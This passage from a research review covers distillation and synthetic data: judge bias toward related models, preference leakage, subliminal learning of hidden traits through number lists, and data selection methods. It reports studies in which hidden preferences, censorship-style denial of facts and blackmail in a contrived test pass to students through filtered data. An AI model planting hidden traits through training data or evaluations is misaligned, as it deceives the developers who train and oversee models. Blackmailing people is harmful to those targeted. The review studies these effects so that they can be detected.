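After training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, Mixtral agreed with humans 57.4% of the time, a drop of 9.89 points. It also chose answers from LLaMa2-based models 4.43 points more often. After training on Mixtral's answers, LLaMa2-7B agreed with humans 4.6 points more often, but it also chose the longer answer 3.45 points more often. Its preference for Mixtral-based answers rose by 2.27 points.

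The researchers interpret this as a skew towards the teacher's family, but a change in judging skill could produce the same numbers. A judge that guesses between two answers agrees with humans about half the time and picks each family about equally often. Mixtral moved towards 50% on all three measures, and it had also lost general ability. LLaMa2-7B began at 52% agreement, barely better than guessing, and may have become a better judge.

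The base model affected preferences more than the training data did. After training on LLaMa2-7B's output, Mixtral still favoured Mixtral-based answers over LLaMa2-based ones, by 55.4% to 43.8%. Self-distilled judges agreed with their original versions more than 80% of the time.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which the judge stays the same and the models it compares have trained on synthetic data. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a student model on each set of answers. The three teachers also served as judges.

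For two judges, 1 and 2, each with its own student, the leakage score is:

Score = ½ · [ (W₁ − A₁) / A₁ + (W₂ − A₂) / A₂ ]

W₁ is the win rate that judge 1 gives its own student, and A₁ is the average win rate that the two judges give that student. W₂ and A₂ are defined the same way for judge 2 and its student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

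With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The pattern was the same with Qwen-2.5-14B as the student. Every large score involved Gemini, so the bias may depend on how much the two teachers' styles differ.

The score was also higher when the model that wrote the data was more closely related to the judge. It was 23.6% when they were the same model, 8.9% when they came from the same series, and 2.8% for older models from the same family. It was still around 20% when the data came from a Mistral model trained on the judge's output, so the favoured traits carried over through an intermediate model.

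Those traits seem to be stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style or formatting, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to between 9 and 10%. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance, although a small classifier trained to identify which student wrote each answer was 82.4% accurate.

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones to check for a bias that poor judging alone would not explain. GPT-4 chose the wrong answer more often when humans preferred another model's answer than when they preferred its own student's, a gap of 17.8 points. Correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples cut the gap to 7.3 points. A lab that uses its own company's model as judge, as the code study did with Command-R+, therefore needs to know which models wrote its training data.

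### Subliminal learning

Style is visible in the text, but a student can also inherit a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In the main experiment, they instructed a teacher to love an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and finetuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The student then often named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

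*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Gemma. When its teacher favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

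A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students moved away from their teachers, naming elephants, dogs or tigers less often than the control. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with teachers that had two favourite colours. When the colours were opposed in the model's internal representation, the student often gained one preference and lost the other. As in the Cohere study, a student can change because of its teacher without becoming more like it.

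*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, called a steering vector. This shift slightly alters which numbers the teacher writes. A student that starts from the same weights can fit those numbers by learning nearly the same shift, which also makes it prefer cats. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed on. Models with different weights represent cats in different directions, which would explain why the effect is weak or absent between them.

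Subliminal learning is a poor explanation for most of the 2024 results because four of the six teacher-student pairs had different weights. The two self-distilled students shared their teachers' weights, but nobody had given those teachers a new trait to pass on.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Many of the experiments, like the 2024 study, use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on whose "rank" limits how freely the model can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they finetuned the whole model.

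In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most. On 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully finetuned student. With 500,000 examples, full finetuning also transferred the preference strongly, so transfer does not require LoRA, and a larger dataset increases the risk.

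Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the preference can depend heavily on context, still stands. One student was trained with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that called it ChatGPT. With that prompt, it named wolves 97.9% of the time. Without the prompt, it did so 13% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training.

Other experiments have found the effect in data other than numbers and across more than one student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five preferences passed strongly through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains in which each student taught the next, and found that a trait faded only slowly once it had reached the first student.

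A judge can also pass on a preference without writing any training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented syllables or numbers and rewarded them using scores from a judge that favoured one animal. The student's preference shifted measurably towards that animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small and typically did not change which animal a student named, and the researchers detected none with judges from another model family. Here the judge's preference alters the model during training, whereas in preference leakage it distorts the evaluation of a finished model.

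### Traits in ordinary answers

The later work closest to the Cohere study uses ordinary prompts and unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues introduced phantom transfer in 2026. A teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers Alpaca prompts, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the preference. The preference can still pass to a different model. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining answers contain faint traces of it, which people and LLM judges can often find. If so, phantom transfer would be ordinary learning from very subtle content, without the shared weights that subliminal learning mostly needs.

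In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) used 20,000 general prompts to test traits that teachers already had. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts on topics that the Chinese government censors. A small Llama model trained on its answers denied about 35%, up from 1%, even after a filter had removed everything related to China. The filter had found only four such examples, so the trait must have passed through other answers. Follow-up experiments suggest that more general political content may be responsible.

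Transfer also depended on the student. In a contrived test, Gemma 4 blackmailed someone almost every time. Training on Gemma's answers raised the blackmail rate in NVIDIA's Nemotron from about 5% to 26%, but a Qwen student trained on Gemma's answers almost never blackmailed anyone. Deleting role-play prompts from Nemotron's training data made no difference, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with another model's cut the rate to 8.7%. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* likewise reports that filtering finetuning data often works surprisingly poorly against such traits, including blackmail and negative emotion in a version of Gemini.

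## Choosing what a student learns, 2024 to 2026

Filters are meant to keep an unwanted trait out of a student by deleting the examples that show it. In the second half of *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro and colleagues instead used active inheritance to steer students towards traits a developer might want.

### How active inheritance works

The method has four steps:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt, either by sampling one teacher repeatedly or by asking several teachers.
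2. Score each answer with an automatic measure, such as its length.
3. Keep the answer with the highest score (or the lowest, if the aim is to reduce something) and discard the others.
4. Finetune the student on the kept answers in the usual way.

If x is a prompt, Y the set of candidate answers and f the measure, the student trains on:

y* = argmax f(x, y), over all y in Y

The measure can be non-differentiable, like a count of tokens or of different words. Finetuning calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would alter the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for such counts, because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the words the same, until one word suddenly switches to another. Active inheritance therefore uses the measure only to pick the data, and the student still trains on the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

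Developers often handle such goals with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. When the goal is to please people, this usually requires a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Some variants also need the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its tokens, which the owners of closed models often don't release. Active inheritance needs only the text of the answers and a program to score them. Earlier projects had also picked the best of several samples, but mostly with a reward model and a single teacher.

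### What selection added

Shimabucoro and colleagues targeted length, lexical diversity and toxicity, with LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral as students. In the single-teacher experiments, LLaMa2-7B wrote ten answers to each prompt. In the multi-teacher experiments, the answers came from LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral, Gemma-7B, Aya-8B and Cohere's much larger Command-R+. The table compares selection with a random baseline.

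| Measure | Student | Teachers | Before | Random picks | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | LLaMa2-7B | one | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| | Mixtral | one | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| | LLaMa2-7B | five | 196 | 344 | 326 |
| | Mixtral | five | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Lexical diversity | LLaMa2-7B | one | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| | Mixtral | one | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| | LLaMa2-7B | five | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
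| | Mixtral | five | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Maximum toxicity | LLaMa2-7B | one | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| | Mixtral | one | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| | LLaMa2-7B | five | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| | Mixtral | five | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

The paper's introduction reports length gains of up to 116%, but most of the growth came from passive inheritance rather than selection. With one teacher, Mixtral's answers grew by 165 tokens, and random picks alone accounted for 142 of those. With five teachers, LLaMa2-7B wrote longer answers after training on random picks than after training on selected ones.

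Toxicity fell substantially only when students trained on selected answers, which put them 17 to 30 points below the random baseline. Random picks made Mixtral more toxic and LLaMa2-7B only slightly less toxic. Selection mattered less for lexical diversity. It beat random picks by 7 to 12 points in every case, but with one teacher, random picks alone produced about half of Mixtral's gain.

The researchers also varied the number of candidates for LLaMa2-7B, using 5, 10 or 25 per prompt from the five teachers. Larger pools increased the gain in lexical diversity but not the gain in length. The longest of 25 answers should on average be longer than the longest of 5, so a student evidently does not just copy the length of its training data.

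The toxicity experiment took its training and test prompts from the same collection of text openings, so it doesn't show how the students would behave in ordinary conversation. The toxicity score also doesn't distinguish a kinder answer from a refusal. In one example from the paper, the original model continued a political rant and scored 0.43, while the finetuned model replied that it could not provide responses containing profanity or insults and scored 0.11. In another, the finetuned model turned a violent opening into a statement about needing help, which is closer to what a developer would want.

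Shimabucoro and colleagues warn that pushing one measure may shift others that they did not monitor. Their example of higher lexical diversity shows how this can happen. When asked which nation first put astronauts on the moon, the finetuned model answered and then added a section of "Additional Information", so the text became more varied partly by going beyond the question.

### Multilingual arbitrage

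With several teachers to hand, a developer can also choose answers by overall quality. This matters particularly for multilingual models, since a teacher that writes well in English may write badly in Turkish. Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Arbitrage*, compared three ways of deciding which teacher's answer to use. (A version called *Multilingual Arbitration* appeared at ACL, a language-processing conference, in 2025.)

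- Fixed routing sends every prompt in a language to a teacher already known to be good at that language.
- Reward-based routing has every available teacher answer, then keeps the answer that a reward model scores highest.
- Learned routing trains a small model to predict those reward scores from the prompt alone, so that only the chosen teacher has to answer.

The pool contained nine models. Aya 23, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 were general-purpose, two others specialised in Chinese and Turkish, and the researchers finetuned four more for groups of languages. The student was Aya 23 8B, Cohere's multilingual model. The researchers took 10,000 English prompts, translated them to obtain 70,000 across seven languages, and finetuned a student on each method's answers. GPT-4 then judged the students on 200 prompts per language.

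The abstract reports a gain of up to 56.5% over the best single teacher, but the body of the paper shows that this is reward-based routing's average gain over students of all three general-purpose teachers. Its gain over the student of Gemma 2, the best of the three, was 28.1%. Learned routing gained 25.6% on average but only 3.2% over Gemma 2's student, and fixed routing gained 34.7% on average.

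These percentages compare wins with losses. Against random routing, the student trained with reward-based routing won 30.6 percentage points more often than it lost, reported as a gain of 119.5%. Those two figures are consistent with it winning about 56% of comparisons and losing 26%. With the same share of ties, a gain of 28.1% would mean about 46 wins and 36 losses per 100 comparisons, still a clear lead across 1,400 prompts.

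Random routing is the fairer baseline, because the single-teacher students had no access to the specialised models. Some of those models had trained on answers from Command-R+, so a comparison with Gemma 2 alone mixes the benefits of routing and extra teachers. Fixed routing beat random routing by 76.8%, and learned routing beat it by 40.6%. Choosing the teacher therefore helped a good deal, although the students' scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks barely differed.

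A preference for long answers can't explain the ranking. Students trained with reward-based routing won by a larger margin than those trained with learned routing, even though they wrote only 164 tokens on average, compared with 243.

Reward-based routing took 30.7% of the Chinese answers from the Chinese specialist but only 0.6% of the Turkish answers from the Turkish one, so a developer can't rely on a model's label alone.

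Two of the paper's other claims need correction. Odumakinde and colleagues say learned routing is nine times more efficient than reward-based routing, but their appendix lists only three to five teachers for any one language, which makes it three to five times more efficient. They also say that languages with fewer resources gained most. This is true of learned routing, with gains of about 52% in Turkish and Ukrainian and 14% in the other five languages. For reward-based routing, they report gains of 56.1% in the first group and 35.7% in the second, but the per-language figures in the appendix average about 56% and 60%. The largest gain of all, 114.5%, was in Chinese.

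Cohere reveals little about how it chooses synthetic data for its products. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026), a disclosure for the EU's AI Act, the company generated synthetic data with its own models, including Command A. It may also use other AI models to generate examples, augment data and evaluate data. The summary does not give amounts or selection methods. Because Command A+ was trained partly on Command A's output, Command A's evaluations of Command A+'s answers may be unreliable.

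### Rewriting the prompts

Routing improves the answers but does not change the prompts. In the arbitrage study, the prompts were machine translations from English, so a student model learned Turkish from questions that English speakers had asked. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompts instead.

The researchers translated real English prompts from users into 12 European languages, using a different sample of up to 10,000 prompts for each language. Google's Gemma3-27B then rewrote the translations in three ways. A "naturalness" rewrite removed awkward traces of translation. Two further rewrites started from those improved prompts. The cultural rewrite replaced foreign references with local ones, and the difficulty rewrite made the task more demanding. In the paper's example, the naturalness rewrite of a German prompt about Thanksgiving dishes uses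 the German word for a harvest festival. The cultural version asks about Christmas in Germany, and the difficult version asks for a shopping list for side dishes.

Gemma also answered every prompt. The student was the pretrained version of Cohere's Command R7B, whose pretraining covered only five of the 12 languages. Each student trained on about 590,000 examples, roughly 48% of which came from the translated or rewritten prompts. The table gives average scores across languages. The last two columns are win rates against the student trained on plain translations, as judged by GPT-4.1.

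| Prompts | Translation quality | Global-MMLU (knowledge) | Include44 (local exams) | MGSM (maths) | mArenaHard (hard requests) | PolyWrite (creative writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 78.6 | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 | – | – |
| Natural | 79.1 | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| Cultural | 80.5 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Difficult | 81.6 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
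| Half cultural, half difficult | 81.0 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 66.9 |

Fixing only the wording of the prompts barely changed the benchmark scores but improved open-ended answers. Changing what the prompts asked for had a much larger effect. The abstract's figure of 35.3% more wins on mArenaHard is the mixed student's win rate (67.7%) minus its loss rate.

The difficulty result is hard to interpret because the harder prompts drew answers 2.2 times as long. The student trained on them saw about twice as much text in the target languages, which might have helped regardless of what the prompts asked. The cultural rewrite doesn't have this problem, because its answers were slightly shorter than those to the translated prompts, and it still produced the best Global-MMLU score. The gain was 7% on culturally sensitive questions and 2% on the rest, as one would expect if the local content mattered.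 The cultural rewrite also raised maths scores by almost ten points, but it is less clear why.

Most of the test prompts for open-ended answers were translations, which should, if anything, have favoured the baseline. Human annotators also preferred the mixed student's creative writing, but Mora and colleagues could arrange this check in only two languages, both well-resourced. The method also depends on a teacher model that is already proficient in the language. In Basque and Welsh, the naturalness rewrite gave lower maths scores than plain translation.

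### Labelling examples instead of discarding them

Active inheritance and reward-based routing discard most of the answers they collect, and data pruning similarly discards text. In *Treasure Hunt*, D’souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) instead kept all the data and labelled it so that a user could later ask for a particular kind of answer.

Their labels, called markers, are short pieces of text that describe an example's domain, task, language, length, quality, format and so on. There are 90 in all. The researchers took them from the datasets' own records where possible and had Command-R+ supply many of the rest. During finetuning, the markers appear after the prompt and again before the answer. The student learns to produce both the markers m and the answer y from the prompt x:

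Loss = −log p( y, m | x, dropout(m) )

"Dropout" means that the researchers randomly hid markers in the prompt, removing all of them from half of the examples and about half of them from the rest. They always kept the markers before the answer, so the student had to infer the missing ones. Without this complete removal, the student learned to depend on seeing markers in the prompt and identified a prompt's domain correctly only 3.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% with complete removal. This training makes markers optional for the user.

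D'souza and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 2.7 million examples in 23 languages, with and without markers. Training with markers raised the win rate against Gemma2-9B from 32.1% to 37.8%, even when users supplied none. The gain was 9.1 points in domains that each made up less than 5% of the training data. On coding tests, where the researchers also tried supplying markers, the rarest skills improved most. Code repair improved by up to 14.1% in relative terms, while writing new code, which was far more common in the data, improved by up to 3.2%. One explanation is that a marker links scattered examples of a rare task, making them easier for the model to draw on.

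Markers also gave users more control. On requests with a word limit, the baseline exceeded the limit 36.6% of the time. The marked model did so 24.7% of the time when it inferred the markers, and 1.25% when the researchers supplied the limit as a length marker. Part of the last improvement comes from a difference in units. The limits were in words but the marker counted tokens, and a text normally has more tokens than words, so an answer of 199 tokens stays well below a limit of 199 words.

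### The culture funnel

The lab's 2026 work combines this method with the interest in culture from *The Art of Asking*. Many people who try to make models respect different cultures rely on prompting, assuming the model already has the knowledge. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined whether training data supplies that knowledge. They had Command A tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by culture, domain, task and place, and used a separate program to identify languages. The cultural tags cover facts, social norms, preferences and biases, and a general tag covers things such as food, holidays and translation.

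| Dataset | Purpose | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Finetuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Alignment with preferences | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Finetuning for reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Finetuning | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Alignment with preferences | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Conversations between users and AI | 23.9% |

UltraFeedback has a larger cultural share than Dolci, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline through the first four datasets. The overall drop after pretraining is still very large. The Aya Dataset and PRISM, which were written by people from many countries, have far higher shares, so the drop isn't inevitable. Cultural matters also come up about twice as often with real users as in Dolci's prompts.

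The researchers attribute much of the drop to the growing share of maths, code and science. Maths alone makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci samples and 89% of OpenThoughts. But the cultural share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it is 88% in CulturaX and 49% in Dolci. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share in each, about 26% of it would be cultural, still far below 65%.

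Some of the remaining gap may come from the method. The tagger read whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens for pretraining data but only the prompts for later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival or a local dish. The CulturaX sample also included 10,000 documents from each language other than English, regardless of how common the language is online. Individual tags are unreliable too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the tagger's cultural labels agreed with the majority of human annotators at 0.27 in English and 0.61 in Hindi. These errors matter less when the difference is as large as 65% versus 0.8%.

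Adding languages covered more places but soon stopped raising the share of cultural samples. Coverage was also uneven. In the Portuguese part of CulturaX, 74% of cultural samples with a location were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal.

Sahu and colleagues then tried two remedies, using an enlarged version of Dolci with translations into 66 languages. The first was to select the 15% of examples with cultural tags and use them to train Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that had already been finetuned. This raised its score on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, by only 0.2 points and lowered its maths score by 5 points.

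The second remedy kept all the data and added markers like those in *Treasure Hunt*. The researchers finetuned Tiny Aya's base model on the full dataset with and without the markers. Markers raised accuracy on NormAd from 65.4% to 73.4% and on BBQ, the test of social bias, from 41.3% to 47.3%. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports these gains as 8% and 6% rather than 8 and 6 percentage points. Maths scores did not change, and accuracy on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, fell by one point.

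The marked model beat Tiny Aya Global by 2.6 points on NormAd but remained almost 20 points behind it on BBQ. Its markers also described domain, task, place and language, and the comparison was between using all the markers and using none. D'souza and colleagues had already found gains from markers mostly unrelated to culture, so the cultural markers may account for only part of the gain.
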